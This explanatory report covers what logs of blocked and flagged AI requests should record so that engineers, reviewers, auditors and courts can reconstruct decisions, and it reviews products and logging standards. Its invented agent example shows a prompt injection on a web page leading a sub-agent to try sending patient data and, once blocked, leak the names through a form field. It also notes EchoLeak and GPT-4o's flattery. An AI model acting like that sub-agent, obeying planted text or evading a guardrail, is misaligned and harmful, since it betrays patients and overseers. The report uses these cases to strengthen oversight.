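# What records of blocked and flagged AI requests should contain to support later oversight

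## What is a guardrail record, and who will need it later?

A guardrail is any check around an AI model that can stop, alter or mark a request, an answer or an action. Companies that run chatbots, coding assistants and similar services use guardrails to keep people from obtaining working malware or instructions for a weapon, and also for routine tasks such as removing email addresses from answers. A guardrail record is the stored entry that describes one guardrail decision. It may be a single line with a time and a category, or it may hold the whole conversation and the settings in force at the time. Engineers usually decide what the record contains while they are building the service, but most of the people who will want it ask for it much later, through a complaint or a court order.

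The entry can hold both content and metadata. Content is the text of the prompt and the answer. Metadata is information about that text, such as the time, the account and the score a screening program gave it. Legal practice makes a similar distinction. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, counts government demands for prompts and responses separately from demands for basic account information, such as names and email addresses. In the second half of 2025, it received 2 demands for prompts and responses and 20 for basic account information. A hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint that a program computes from data, falls somewhere between content and metadata. It changes if the data changes, so a service can use it to recognise a text without keeping the text. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the company uses a hash to remember for about an hour which model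 last served a conversation, without storing the messages.

### One request, step by step

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for developers who build applications on rented models, lists four points at which a guardrail can act: the user's input, the call that an agent proposes to make to a tool, the tool's response, and the final output. An agent is a model that acts through other software, called tools, for instance by searching a database or running a command. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes much the same arrangement and adds a pause for a person's approval before actions with side effects, such as cancelling an order.

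The input usually goes first to a classifier, a model trained to sort text into categories of harm. The classifier produces a score for each category, and the guardrail acts when a score passes a cut-off called the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free screening model, gives an example result for a still from a war film. Violence scores 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1 and is marked "true", while graphic violence scores 0.38 and is marked "false". The result doesn't include the thresholds, so someone reading it a year later can infer only that the threshold for violence was below 0.86.

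The developer decides what happens after a high score. A flag marks the request or the account for review, while a block stops the request, answer or action from going through. One often happens without the other, so Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* gives several risks separate "detected" and "filtered" fields. This lets a developer allow a detected request through and still know about it. Requests that are neither blocked nor flagged are allowed traffic.

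Classifiers sometimes block or flag harmless requests (false positives) and miss harmful ones (false negatives). In a complaint on Microsoft's site, *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a developer reports that the filter labeled a French instruction "Sexual (medium)" when it only told a chatbot to ask users whether they preferred formal or informal address. Anthropic's billing rules are a rough guide to which categories have more false positives. As of September 2026, the company charges for requests blocked before any output only in categories where it measures few false positives, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

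The trace an input block leaves depends largely on the provider. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a response with HTTP status 200, the web's success code, and a field called "stop_reason" that reads "refusal". A second field gives a category such as "cyber" and a sentence of explanation, though both can be permanently empty. In a batch job, the blocked request comes back as a "succeeded" result. Redpanda, which sells a gateway between applications and models, returns a message that the developer wrote in advance. According to Redpanda's *Review Blocked Requests*, a person in a chat window sees that message as though the model had written it, while an agent that hits the same guardrail generally gets an HTTP 403 error.

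If the input passes, the model may still decline in its own words. This is a refusal in the proper sense, and it is the hardest outcome to find in the records because it is ordinary text like any other answer. Anthropic's interface puts the label "refusal" on a block by a separate classifier, so an analyst who counts that label will miss every case in which the model itself declined. OpenAI notes that a model's refusal can also set off a flag on the output, since it may discuss the harmful thing it is declining to help with, so a flagged answer can come from a model that behaved as its makers intended.

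Many services stream the answer to the user as the model produces it, so an output classifier can step in when the user has already read half of it. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text in that case, which is sensible for the application but unhelpful to anyone who later needs to know what the user saw. An output guardrail can also redact, masking part of the text and letting the rest through. Redpanda's gateway, for example, replaces an email address with the marker {EMAIL}.

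A developer can also have Anthropic's service pass a blocked request to a second model. The user then gets a normal answer, and the response ends with the normal stop reason. A marker inside the content and a list of attempts record the block. On later turns the service may go straight to the second model, and those turns carry no marker because no model declined them. A record built from the stop reason alone would miss both the block and the switch to a second model.

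For agents, a guardrail allows or blocks individual actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check in the coding tool that lets safe actions run and blocks risky ones. If an action is blocked, the model looks for another route. One task can therefore leave several blocked attempts followed by a success, and a reviewer can learn little from the records of these attempts unless they are linked.

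A control may not run at every checkpoint. In Foundry, the guardrail a developer assigns to an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model. If the agent's guardrail checks only input and output for violence, Foundry doesn't scan tool calls for it, even if the model's guardrail includes that check. An investigator who later finds no violence flag on a tool call can't tell from that whether Foundry scanned the call and found no violence or never scanned it.

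A check that breaks down can leave the same blank. In OpenAI's guardrails library for developers, a guardrail that fails to run returns "not triggered" by default, just as it would for a harmless request. Redpanda's gateway instead rejects the request with an error when a guardrail it evaluates itself fails to run. That is worse for the customer, but it makes the failure visible.

Action against the account comes last and takes longer. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag an account or a conversation. Trained staff then review it in context, including the surrounding messages and any pattern over time. They may dismiss the flag, escalate it or ban the user, and OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Unlike a block, a ban applies to a person's access to the whole service.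 It also often rests on more than one event. Anthropic lists repeated violations as one ground for a ban, and it ties warnings to business customers to thresholds of violating behaviour across the whole account. A ban changes the account's status, but nobody can check the reasoning afterwards unless the provider also stores a link to the flags behind it.

All of these traces exist at the moment of the decision, but they are not always kept. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* says that logging of prompts and answers is off until customers turn it on. They must configure logging of guardrail evaluations separately, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. When Redpanda's gateway runs on top of Bedrock, its audit log does not attribute a block to the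 guardrail, so staff have to look up the trace of the individual request. Some customers also arrange for the provider to store no prompts or answers after processing, which the industry calls zero data retention.

### Who comes looking, and what they ask

The first person to open the record is normally an engineer who wants to know why the guardrail fired. By default, the engineer has a debugging log that lists the time, the address called, the status code and how long the request took. These fields don't show whether a guardrail intervened. Bedrock, like Anthropic's service, returns status 200 when one has, and AWS's *Test your guardrail* shows the intervention as a field in the body of the response. A team that watches only error rates will therefore not notice when a badly tuned classifier blocks its customers' requests.

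Adding the category and score to a record helps, but is not always enough to repeat the decision. OpenAI's sample result lists the screening model as "omni-moderation-latest". The company plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns that developers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate. Two records with the same model name may therefore refer to different models.

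A safety reviewer has the harder job of judging whether a person is dangerous. OpenAI notes that a single message can seem harmless while a pattern within or across conversations suggests something worse. The reverse surely happens too, as when an alarming sentence turns out to belong to a novel. To decide whether to call the police, the reviewer therefore needs the text of the request, the conversation around it and the account's earlier flags, not just a list of status codes.

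A user who is blocked or banned by mistake will want to know why. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify users of its reasons, and offers an appeal by email. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* says that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans on appeal, or roughly one for every nine or ten appeals. That ratio is not a false positive rate for guardrails, because the bans also cover breaches of the terms of service and accounts from unsupported countries, and most banned users never appealed. Still, staff had to revisit a very large number of old decisions. The person handling an appeal has little to go on besides the user's version of events if the only recorded reason for the decision is an empty category field.

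An auditor checks whether the guardrail does what the company says it does. For example, Anthropic reports that in its own testing, Claude Code's automatic check caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. To see whether this holds in live use, an auditor could work out how many of the blocked commands were harmless. To find out how many dangerous commands got through, the auditor would also need a sample of the allowed commands, with enough detail to judge them. The debugging log has one advantage here over a file of blocks because it has a line for every request. But that line contains neither the text nor the score, so the auditor can see how much traffic the guardrail let through but not whether it should have.

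Regulators and courts want to know who knew what, and when. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) use an invented case to illustrate how hard this can be to determine. A bank's mortgage assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable product. Months later, the bank's compliance team tries to establish which model version was running, which prompt templates were active, who approved the release and whether anyone applied an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues argue that in many organisations this information is scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

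Their remedy is an audit trail, a time-ordered set of records that is protected against undetected change and puts approvals and waivers next to the technical events. A debugging log has no place for approvals, and it may no longer exist when someone asks for it. That risk is one reason governments send preservation requests, which ask a company to keep an account's data while they obtain the legal authority to see it. Anthropic received seven of these requests in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts.

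These readers use the records for three main purposes. The first is reconstruction, which means working out what happened in a single case and under which rules. The second is detecting drift, a change over time in how well a guardrail separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The third is noticing evasion, when someone rewords a blocked request or opens a new account until something gets through. A detailed record of one block may be enough for reconstruction, but drift and evasion only show up across many records. Part of the evidence for both is in the allowed traffic, which a service loses if it stores only blocked and flagged requests.

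## What must a record contain for one decision to be reconstructed?

An investigator reconstructing a block usually starts from a complaint. They have to find the event and determine which rules applied, what the guardrail did, and what the user saw. An invented case shows which fields they need.

At 11:12 p.m. on 2 September 2026, a hospital pharmacist in Chicago asks a drug-information assistant how much acetaminophen (paracetamol) is toxic for a 50-kilogram adult. A patient has just come in after swallowing an unknown number of tablets. The company that runs the assistant screens every question with a self-harm classifier, which scores this one 0.83. The threshold for blocking is 0.80, so the guardrail blocks the question and shows the pharmacist a crisis line number. On 12 October, the company raises the threshold to 0.90 because the guardrail has been blocking too many clinicians' questions.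 The pharmacist's complaint arrives on 4 November. The investigator types the same question into the assistant and gets an answer.

With nothing else to go on, the investigator might well decide that the pharmacist had misremembered. The full record points elsewhere:

```
record_id            gr-7f3a91
request_id           req-58c20e
session_id           ses-0b41d7, turn 3
account_id           hospital-114, user-27
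time_utc             2026-09-03T04:12:36Z
checkpoint           input
model_version        base-model-2026-08-11
system_prompt        pharmacy-help-v14
policy_version       policy-31
guardrail            self-harm-screen
classifier_version   sh-2026-07-02
classifier_input     turn 3 only
check_status         completed
category             self-harm
score                0.83
threshold            0.80
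action               blocked
shown_to_user        message-06-v2, delivered in full
text_pointer         restricted-store/c-90f2
earlier_turns        restricted-store/c-90f0, c-90f1
```

From this record, the investigator can establish that the guardrail blocked the question, that it acted as the company had configured it, and that a score of 0.83 would pass today. The stored text shows a clinician asking about a patient, so the block was a false positive. Removing each field in turn, with the others left in place, shows which of these findings depend on it.

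### Finding the event

Without `account_id`, the investigator has only an approximate time and a paraphrase of the question. On a busy service, several people may ask about acetaminophen overdoses in the same hour, and the investigator couldn't prove which block was the pharmacist's. The field has two parts because the hospital has one contract and many employees. With only the hospital's number, the investigator couldn't tell whether five blocked requests came from the same pharmacist or from five different ones.

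The `request_id` matters because a single prompt leaves entries in several systems. Google Cloud's *Correlate Model Armor logs with Gemini Enterprise logs* describes how one prompt to Gemini Enterprise, a workplace assistant, produces three log entries. The entry from Model Armor, the screening service, has the detailed verdict but neither the user's identity nor the trace, an identifier that follows a request from program to program. A second entry has the identity and the trace, and a third repeats the overall verdict without the detail. To join the first two, the customer has to extract a session token from a longer label, replace some of its characters, and search for a match in the other log. If every system wrote the same request ID into its entry, the customer could match the entries directly.

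The `session_id` links the record to the rest of the conversation, including whatever came after the block. If the pharmacist reworded the question and got an answer a minute later, the block did little harm, but a reviewer couldn't tell that from the record of the block alone. Each decision also has its own `record_id`, because one request can pass through several guardrails and produce several decisions.

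The time of a decision is easy to misread. The pharmacist correctly remembers 2 September, but the record is dated 3 September because it uses UTC, the world's reference time. UTC was five hours ahead of Chicago that night. By 4 November, Chicago has returned to winter time and the gap is six hours, so an investigator who uses the current gap to convert the pharmacist's time to UTC will look an hour too late. UTC has no seasonal changes, so entries from servers in different places still line up. Ojewale and colleagues suggest the RFC 3339 format for audit trails, which puts the date, the time and the offset from UTC into one string, as in the record above. A log entry can also reach storage late or out of order. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Security*, which lists the log fields for the company's AI firewall, has separate fields for when the firewall generated an entry and when the logging service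 received it.

### Working out which rules applied

Deleting `threshold` probably does the most damage, because it leads to a wrong conclusion, while other deletions leave a gap. The investigator sees a score of 0.83, looks up the current threshold of 0.90, and decides that the guardrail malfunctioned. An engineer could then spend days on a fault that doesn't exist. If the company has kept a copy of policy-31, the investigator can find the threshold there. It is still worth storing the number in the record too, because a company may try a new setting on some of its users first, or override one for a single customer. The investigator can then compare the threshold applied that night with the one the policy specified, and report any mismatch as a finding.

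Without `policy_version`, the investigator still knows that the threshold was 0.80, but not how the policy defined self-harm or whether it contained a hospital exemption that failed to work. Google Cloud's *Configure logging* describes a partial substitute. Model Armor customers can log every change to the templates that hold their filters and thresholds. If someone had turned this option on beforehand, the investigator could match the time of the block against the dated log of changes.

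Without `score`, the record shows only that the question scored above 0.80. The score might have been 0.81 or 0.99, so the investigator can't tell the pharmacist whether the same question would get through now. Microsoft's filter annotations have the same limitation. For harms such as violence and self-harm, they give a severity on a four-step scale from "safe" to "high", with no number. That is enough to work out which requests would get through if a company later decides to allow "medium", but not if Microsoft moves the boundary between "medium" and "high".

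The score also depends on the version of the classifier that produced it. A text that scored 0.83 in July's version might score 0.70 or 0.95 in the next one. If the record omits `classifier_version`, a reviewer can only guess whether the same text would pass today.

The `guardrail` and `checkpoint` fields show where the block came from. The assistant in the example runs on a rented model whose provider has its own filters. If the provider's filter had blocked the question, raising the company's own threshold to 0.90 would not have helped any pharmacists. The `category` field shows which rule the guardrail applied. This question could plausibly fall under self-harm or dangerous substances, but only self-harm explains the crisis line.

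Deleting `model_version` or `system_prompt` loses almost no useful information here, because the guardrail stopped the question before the model received it. (The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer gives the model before each conversation.) Both fields matter much more when the model refuses or when a guardrail blocks the model's answer. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes two relevant cases. In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model excessively flattering, and even OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes had combined to cause it. In May, a change to the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot, led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. If investigators had records of the Grok answers with the model version but not the system prompt version,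 they would have looked for the cause in the wrong component.

### What the guardrail did and what the user saw

The `action` field has to record what the guardrail actually did, because an investigator can't reliably infer this from the score or the settings. Some guardrails only flag requests that score above the threshold. The same setting can also produce different outcomes. In Redpanda's gateway, for example, a customer can set a guardrail to mask personal details in a user's prompt. If the prompt is going to Amazon's Bedrock, Bedrock masks the details and passes the rest to the model. With other providers, the same setting blocks the whole request.

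The pharmacist's main grievance may be that a professional with a patient waiting was given a crisis line number, and the investigator can't assess that without `shown_to_user`. The field holds a version number because the company may reword the message before anyone complains. "Delivered in full" would matter more for a block partway through a streamed answer, when the record needs to show where the text stopped.

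The `text_pointer` leads to the question itself, in a store that fewer people can open. Take it away and the investigator can confirm that the guardrail followed its rules but not that it was wrong to block, because 0.83 looks the same for a pharmacist and for someone in danger. A hash of the question would help only if the pharmacist still had the exact wording. (How much text a service ought to keep is a harder question, because privacy weighs against it.)

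Even the text is ambiguous on its own. The pharmacist had used the two previous turns to ask how to dose acetylcysteine, the antidote, and when to take a blood sample. An investigator without `earlier_turns` would miss the best evidence that the question was clinical. The `classifier_input` field shows that the classifier did not receive those turns, so the company might fix the problem by giving it the whole conversation. If the classifier had received all three turns and still returned 0.83, the company would have to retrain or replace it.

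### When the check itself fails

`check_status` is useful when a record has no score. In the pharmacist's case it looks redundant, because a score implies that the classifier ran. As of April 2026, Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* stated that if the Azure OpenAI filter is down or too slow to check an answer, the request completes without filtering. The response has the normal status code and stop reason, and the only sign of the failure is an error message inside the filter results. An application that saves only the answer permanently loses that message.

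Suppose the self-harm classifier had timed out that night and the service had let the question through. Without `check_status`, the record would look like that of a harmless question about opening hours. The failure would have helped the pharmacist, but if someone else had used the answer to harm themselves, the investigator would need to know whether the classifier had misclassified the question or had returned no result, because a timeout would call for a faster or more reliable service rather than a better classifier.

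A record should distinguish a check that found nothing from one that failed or never ran. LiteLLM, which passes requests to many different model providers, does this well. Its *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* gives every request one of five guardrail statuses: the guardrail found nothing, flagged something but let it pass, intervened, failed to respond, or did not run. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* likewise has one field for whether any filter matched and another for the result of the invocation. The record also needs the action next to the status, because a check that fails to respond can stop a request, as in Redpanda's gateway, or let it through, as in Azure OpenAI. An investigator can't rely on the configuration to show that a check ran, because a disabled guardrail in Redpanda's product keeps all its settings but skips the evaluation.

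### Why running it again may not reproduce the decision

On 4 November the investigator began by repeating the question, a natural step that settles very little. The company had raised the threshold since September and may also have replaced the classifier. The investigator also typed the question into a fresh conversation, which would matter for any guardrail that reads earlier turns. Each of these could explain an answer in November, and the pharmacist could also have been wrong.

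An investigator can test the effects of the classifier and the threshold by changing one at a time. If the company still has the July classifier, running the stored text through it should give 0.83 again, or something very close. Running the same text through the current classifier then shows whether the score has changed, and comparing each score with 0.80 and 0.90 separates the effect of the classifier from that of the threshold. These tests require a record of both the text and the versions.

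A refusal by the model is harder to repeat, because language models choose their words partly at random. If a model declines a question one time in five, an investigator who re-runs the question once will probably get an answer and could easily conclude that the refusal never happened. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to include the exact model and system version and the run-time settings. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, and the random seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. They add that a faithful reconstruction may need the same run-time environment and, in severe cases, access to the inside of the model, which only the developer can grant. If the developer has retired that version of the model, the original record is the only direct evidence left.

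Even a perfect record shows that 0.83 was above 0.80, but not why a clinical question scored 0.83. Ojewale and colleagues make the same point about audit trails in general, which establish the order of events but leave people to work out the causes. The investigator can learn something about the cause by editing the stored question, for instance by replacing "toxic" with "maximum safe", and rerunning the old classifier to see how the score changes.

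### What researchers recommend keeping

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for such records, arguing that logs of an agent's inputs and outputs would let investigators trace a harm to its source and connect it to particular choices by the user. The paper left the level of detail open. A company might store summaries or samples, while a regulator might require a record of everything an agent does in a high-risk setting. More detail makes an investigation easier, but it costs more to store, takes more expertise to analyse, and exposes more of the user's life.

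A year later, Ezell and colleagues turned this into a list based on the possible causes of an incident. Some causes lie in the system, such as its training data or system prompt. Others lie in the context, such as a vague request or a malicious web page. The rest are errors in a particular run, where the agent overlooks or misreads something, chooses badly, or carries out a sound plan incorrectly. A stored system prompt helps identify system causes, the user's prompt and outside documents help identify contextual causes, and the model's written reasoning, its answers and the log's metadata help identify all three kinds.

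They recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents store complete inputs and outputs by default, for the model and for every other component, including classifiers and guardrails. These records should include timestamps, anonymised user and session identifiers, location data and component identifiers. For each new model version, developers should also log changes to the training and the surrounding software. Companies would keep the complete logs for an initial period, which they could extend if an investigation needed more time. They suggest a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or would be worse, such as when an agent handles someone's money or reads about weapons.

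Their model for this is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a detected violation. The complaint in the pharmacist's case came after about two months, so under that policy the text would still exist if the company had treated the block as a detected violation, but not if it had treated the question as ordinary traffic. False positives are a problem for such a rule, because a reviewer who correctly clears the pharmacist might cause the text to be deleted sooner.

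Ojewale and colleagues start from the organisation and its decisions, and their entries are much smaller. Every entry has the same core fields: an ID, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, a free-form field for details, and a few fields that protect the entry against tampering. A guardrail's intervention is one type of event. To limit privacy risks and volume, its entry can hold hashes and redacted summaries and point to fuller logs with stricter access, like the pointers in the pharmacist's record. They want to preserve only enough settings for a reviewer to see when a change in configuration could explain a change in results.

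In their audit trail, the investigator would find an entry for 12 October, when the threshold rose to 0.90, and an approval giving the reason and the name of the person responsible. If the reason was a run of complaints from clinicians, the company knew about the problem before the pharmacist wrote in. The complete inputs and outputs that Ezell and colleagues recommend would not necessarily include this information.

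The weakness of Ojewale and colleagues' design is that its core fields don't require a score, a threshold or a policy version. These would go into the free-form details, where each company decides what to write. The design does allow profiles that add compulsory fields for a particular sector, and a profile for guardrails would be an obvious addition. Their demonstration software shows why it would help. Its ready-made component for live services logs the path and method of a request, hashes of the request and response, the time taken, and optionally a short preview. With those fields, the investigator could prove that the pharmacist had sent a request and received a response, but not that a guardrail had intervened.

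### Extra fields for an agent's tool call

A blocked action raises questions that a blocked question doesn't. Suppose that the pharmacist asks the same assistant, now working as an agent, to reorder acetylcysteine. The assistant hands the job to a purchasing sub-agent, which opens a supplier's web page. Hidden text on the page instructs any AI that reads it to send over the ward's patient list. This kind of attack is called prompt injection. The sub-agent proposes to send the file, and a guardrail blocks the call. The record needs these fields in addition to the earlier ones:

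```
task_id              task-3310
previous_attempt     none
tool                 send_file, version 2.3
arguments            file: ward-patients.csv
                     to: orders@supplier.example
permission           user-27's file access, lent for this task
delegated_by         user-27 > assistant > purchasing sub-agent
prompted_by          web page, copy at restricted-store/c-a113
tool_result          none, blocked before the call
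```

Without the arguments, the investigator knows that the agent tried to send a file, which might have been the order form, but not which file or to whom. Without `permission`, nobody can tell whether the agent used access the pharmacist had lent it or credentials it had found elsewhere. Ezell and colleagues list several ways an agent can get into a tool, including the user's credentials, the developer's, and an account the agent created for itself, and each needs a different fix.

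The `delegated_by` field separates the person who set the task from the program that acted. If the record contained only "user-27", the pharmacist would appear to have tried to send patient data to a supplier. Chan and colleagues proposed that an agent should carry identifying information, including whether a user or another agent had started it. They also noted in 2024 that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a sub-agent, so this field is only as reliable as the software that starts the sub-agents.

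The outside content matters most for finding the cause, and it is the easiest thing to lose. An attacker can edit a web page the next day, so the record has to point to a saved copy, not just an address. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email, without any action by the user. The public advisories described what had happened but not how or why the model complied. To find that out, they argue, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. The reasoning could show whether the model treated the hidden text as a request from its user, although models' stated reasoning doesn't always match how they reached an answer.

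Suppose that four seconds after the block, the sub-agent pastes the patients' names into the order form's comment box, and the guardrail lets it through. An investigator with only the first record would conclude that no data had left the hospital. That record can't list an attempt that hadn't happened yet, so the later record has to refer to the first through `previous_attempt`, and the company therefore has to record the allowed call as well as the blocked one. Chan and colleagues suggest that tool providers keep logs too. The supplier's logs would show the order and the names, but not the blocked file, because it never arrived.

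Ezell and colleagues add some details that a company might not think to store: the instructions the agent had for using the tool, any errors the tool returned, and the state of the tool before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

### What three products log

Kong sells a gateway that sits between a company's applications and the models they use. Its *AI Gateway audit log reference* lists different fields depending on whose guardrail the customer has connected. The table compares Kong's guardrail fields with those of LiteLLM and the Palo Alto Networks firewall.

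| What the investigator needs | Kong | LiteLLM | Palo Alto Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asked | Caller's ID, or "unknown" | Hashed access key, optional user ID | IP address |
| Policy version | Only for AWS guardrails | No named field | Profile name, no version |
| Score | No named field | No named field | Four-level event severity |
| Threshold | Only for Azure checks | No named field | No named field |
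| Failed check | No named field | Own status | Incident type for latency limits |
| User's text | Optional | Optional | No named field |

None of the three has named fields for both the score and the threshold, so the investigator could not use any of them to confirm the central fact of the pharmacist's case, that the score of 0.83 was above the threshold of 0.80. With an AWS guardrail, Kong logs a version number that the investigator could look up, but the field can also read "DRAFT", which presumably stays the same when someone edits the draft. With an Azure check, Kong logs the threshold that the text breached but not how far the text exceeded it. The IP address that the firewall records may identify the hospital but not the pharmacist, if the whole building shares one connection.

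Some existing fields are easy to misread. Kong's guardrails share fields with names such as "blocked_content" and "block_source". Most of the guardrails fill these in even when the customer has set the gateway to let detected requests continue, so an investigator could mistake a flagged request for a blocked one. LiteLLM uses the status "intervened" both when a text is blocked and when it is altered.

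For agents, the largest gap is in Kong's record of denied tool calls. When an access rule denies a call, the gateway rejects it before it would log the request. The remaining entry contains the tool's name, the caller and the word "deny". If an access rule had stopped the purchasing sub-agent, the hospital would know that the sub-agent had tried to send a file, but would know nothing about the patient list. LiteLLM records more, with fields for the tool's name and arguments and an optional one for its result. Linking repeated attempts has also become harder. Kong used to group an agent's calls by session ID, but the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, has no sessions. A company now needs its own task ID to link the attempts.

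LiteLLM also has an open-ended field for whatever a guardrail returns, where a developer could put the score, threshold and policy version. But according to LiteLLM's *Incident Report* (2026), when customers' own guardrails returned the entire request, the logs could include access keys in plain text, visible to administrators and to anyone who could open the connected monitoring systems. Named fields for the score, threshold and policy version would give developers less reason to use the open-ended one.

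## What do existing logging standards ask for, and what do they leave out?

No widely used standard requires logs to include the score or the threshold, so Kong, LiteLLM and Palo Alto Networks break no standard by leaving either out. General security standards cover the basics of a log entry, such as the time and the source. Two newer drafts deal specifically with AI systems, but they leave companies to decide which events matter.

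### General security logging

Kent and Souppaya's *Guide to computer security log management* (2006), which the US standards agency NIST publishes as SP 800-92, is the oldest of the general guides. It mostly covers how to run a logging operation. It recommends that an organisation adopt a policy specifying which components keep logs, which events they log, and which details they log about each event. The pharmacist's hospital could follow this advice fully and never store a guardrail score, because the hospital decides which details to log.

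Scarfone and Souppaya published a draft revision, *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide*, in October 2023, and NIST's *Log Management* reports that the agency is still working through the public comments. The revision covers only planning, not deploying logging technology or using the data, so the finished version is unlikely to include a list of fields.

The *Logging Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security advice for software developers, covers what individual log entries should contain. Each entry must record what happened, when, where and who was involved. The cheat sheet also suggests further details, several of which would have helped in the pharmacist's case. They include an identifier that links all the events in one interaction, a confidence rating for what the program detected, and the response the user saw. OWASP also warns developers against logging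 access tokens and passwords, the mistake behind LiteLLM's incident.

The cheat sheet has no event type for a guardrail decision. The closest is an input validation failure, such as letters in a phone number field. That kind of check applies a fixed rule, so the rule and the input are enough to explain the result. A guardrail's result also depends on a score and a cut-off, and a developer who logs a block as a validation failure has no reason to record either.

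The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a shared format for describing events from different companies' security products. It sorts events into classes, each with its own fields. The mid-2025 releases had no class for guardrail decisions. The closest fit was "Detection Finding", meant for alerts such as the discovery of malware. That class has an optional confidence score, and an add-on set of fields can record whether the product allowed or blocked the activity and which version of a policy it applied.

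A company could store much of the pharmacist's record this way, but the classifier's score of 0.83 would fit awkwardly. A security analyst would probably read it as the chance that the alert was correct, but it may not be a probability. A product also normally creates a finding only when it detects something, so allowed traffic would need a different class of event, and an auditor would have to combine the two.

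OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data programs produce about their own operation, fits AI services more closely. It represents a request as a trace of timed steps, so the guardrail's check and the model's answer can share an identifier. This would have solved the matching problem in Google Cloud's logs. Its conventions for generative AI, which the project still labelled as in development in late 2025, have fields that identify the conversation and the model that answered, and fields for the temperature, the random seed, and a tool's name, arguments and result. Recording the text of prompts and answers is off by default.

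Those conventions had no dedicated guardrail event either. They allow "content_filter" as the reason an answer ended, which shows that a filter stopped it but not which one or why. There is also an event for evaluating an answer's quality, with fields for a score, a label and an explanation. A developer could use it for the self-harm classifier and enter 0.83 as the score, but would have to invent a field for the threshold. Another developer would probably give that field a different name, so an auditor's search written for one company's logs would miss the threshold in the other's.

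### The two AI drafts

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a draft of ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is a draft of prEN 18229-1, a European standard meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. According to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), the international standard supplies the technical content, and the European one fits that content to the law. If the EU cites the European standard in its Official Journal, authorities will presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The European draft incorporates at least part of ISO/IEC 24970 by reference, so a company will need both.

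Neither the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, nor the European one, prEN 18229-1, was finished by the summer of 2026. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) reports that the international standard had reached its final draft by June and that the European one was out for comment until 27 July. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed both as under development in July. Catalogue entries give planned publication dates of 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970. The international edition may appear sooner. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a project page from Germany's standards body, lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026.

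The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970 lists what a log entry "can" include: a time, a source, an event code, the data itself and a severity level. It doesn't require these fields, because "can" in a standard expresses only a possibility, while "shall" expresses a requirement. The draft's "shall" clauses concern which events to log. Companies must choose these events on the basis of risk, and must explain and justify their criteria in their technical documentation. A company could therefore decide not to log allowed requests, but it would have to put its reasons in writing, and an auditor could challenge them.

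The draft also lists triggers for logging, such as a user's request, the outcome of that request, a potential attack, an unusual input, model drift and human intervention. None is specifically a block or a flag, so one company might log the pharmacist's block as the outcome of a request and another as a potential attack. A third might decide blocks are routine and log nothing.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary from the German electrical engineering association, lists what logs should contain under the draft. Most of the items concern errors: the code and severity, any retry or fallback, the message shown to the user, and how the system recovered. The rest are timestamps, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user IDs. This list would work well for a classifier that times out, but in the pharmacist's case every component worked as configured. The draft defines an error as a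 discrepancy between a computed value and the correct one, which might include a false positive, but the software can't log a false positive as an error if it hasn't detected it.

The European draft helpfully defines an event to include an expected change that does not happen, so a self-harm check that should have run but didn't would count. But its examples of events, such as temperature readings, a device switching off, and processor load, have more to do with machinery than with chatbots.

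Its definition of traceability is narrower than a complainant would want. The logs must allow an authority or the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) to verify that the system was operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The pharmacist's assistant might well pass that test, because the guardrail applied its approved threshold to a question of the kind the assistant was built to answer. The logs could satisfy the authority without containing the two earlier questions that showed the block was a mistake.

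The provider also sets the level of traceability, taking account of the system's purpose and the hazards the provider has identified. The draft attaches extra requirements to some hazards, including those that could cause irreversible harm. An overdose is one example, so the provider of a drug-information assistant would have to do more than the provider of a recipe chatbot. But this depends on the provider identifying the hazard. A provider that considers only the danger of answering someone who intends self-harm may overlook the danger of refusing a clinician.

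### Article 12 and the general chatbot

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. According to VDE, these logs should help identify emerging risks and substantial modifications to the system, let the provider monitor it after release, and let the organisation using it monitor its operation. BSI's *AI system logging*, an early proposal for a logging standard, quotes the November 2022 draft of the Act at length. These purposes have changed little since that draft.

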